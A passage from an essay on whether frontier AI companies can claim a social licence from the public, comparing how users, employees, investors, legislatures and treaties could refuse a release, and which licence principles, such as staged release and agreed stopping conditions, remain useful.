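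When so many people have a say, it also can't mean that each of them has a right to refuse. If each of eight billion people could veto a release and only one in a million did, 8,000 people would block it and impose their choice on everyone who wanted the medicine. So the public would have to decide by some kind of vote or through representatives, an arrangement that looks much more like a government than a licence.

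Some philosophers would give more say to those with more at stake. This helps when assessors know who is in danger. In the invented biological case, residents of the target city should have more say than people on another continent. But if the danger is that humans lose control of AI, almost everyone's life is at stake, so this approach again amounts to one person, one vote worldwide.

### Who else could refuse

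Users have some power because AI companies need more of them. OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more cash than they take in and have to win over businesses and government agencies to justify their valuations, according to an opinion piece in The Manila Times (2026). A government department that cancels a contract for 50,000 employees has more influence than almost any individual. But users are a poor substitute for the public. Daily users may be the least willing to give AI up, and in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults by Just Capital (2026), 29% of them wanted an industry coalition to oversee AI, compared with 18% of all adults.

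Employees are few, hard to replace and well informed. In 2018 thousands of Google's employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company did not renew it. That decision didn't bind later managers, though, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Employees also often own shares in the company, and nobody chose them to represent people outside it.

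Investors can refuse money to companies that need enormous amounts of it. They have good reason to worry about lawsuits, bans and expensive delays. But they may also profit if a company takes a risk that falls mostly on other people, so the public shouldn't count on them to refuse on its behalf.

Legislatures have a better claim to refuse, since voters can remove their members, and they can stop a release by passing a law. The data centre votes suggest that politicians respond when enough people care. But a legislature's authority ends at the border, and foreigners may not trust it. Stanford HAI cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Many of the most capable models come from the two less trusted countries.

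Only a treaty could cover everyone exposed to the risk. States could agree on a common limit and on inspections, and give countries without an AI industry a vote on both. Seabed mining shows how such an agreement can fail if a powerful country stays out. A treaty also represents governments, some of which represent their own people poorly. It still seems the best hope for the resident of Lagos, who can't object to a local data centre because there isn't one, and who may not pay for an AI subscription that they could cancel in protest.

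### The parts worth keeping

Several parts of the licence idea still make sense without a local community. A company shouldn't treat the absence of a law against its model as evidence that people accept the risk. It should explain the dangers to them as plainly as the benefits, which the care.data leaflets failed to do. It should also be ready to show what the public gets in return and who would hold it to its promises.

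An AI company can't make the kind of bargain with the whole world that it could make with its neighbours. Amazon could offer Loudoun's residents something they valued, but the same $70 million divided among eight billion people would come to less than a cent each. Even $100 billion would be only $12.50 each. More importantly, no one could accept the payment on everyone else's behalf. An AI company can't truthfully claim a social licence from the world, even if it surveys its customers or the people who live near its data centre.

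Mining companies also have to keep their neighbours' acceptance after the mine opens. A frontier AI company can respect the same requirement if it runs the model on its own computers, releases it in stages and agrees beforehand on what would make it stop. If a legislature later withdraws its permission, the company can switch the model off. If people have already downloaded the model, withdrawing permission may stop the company from distributing it but can't bring back their copies.
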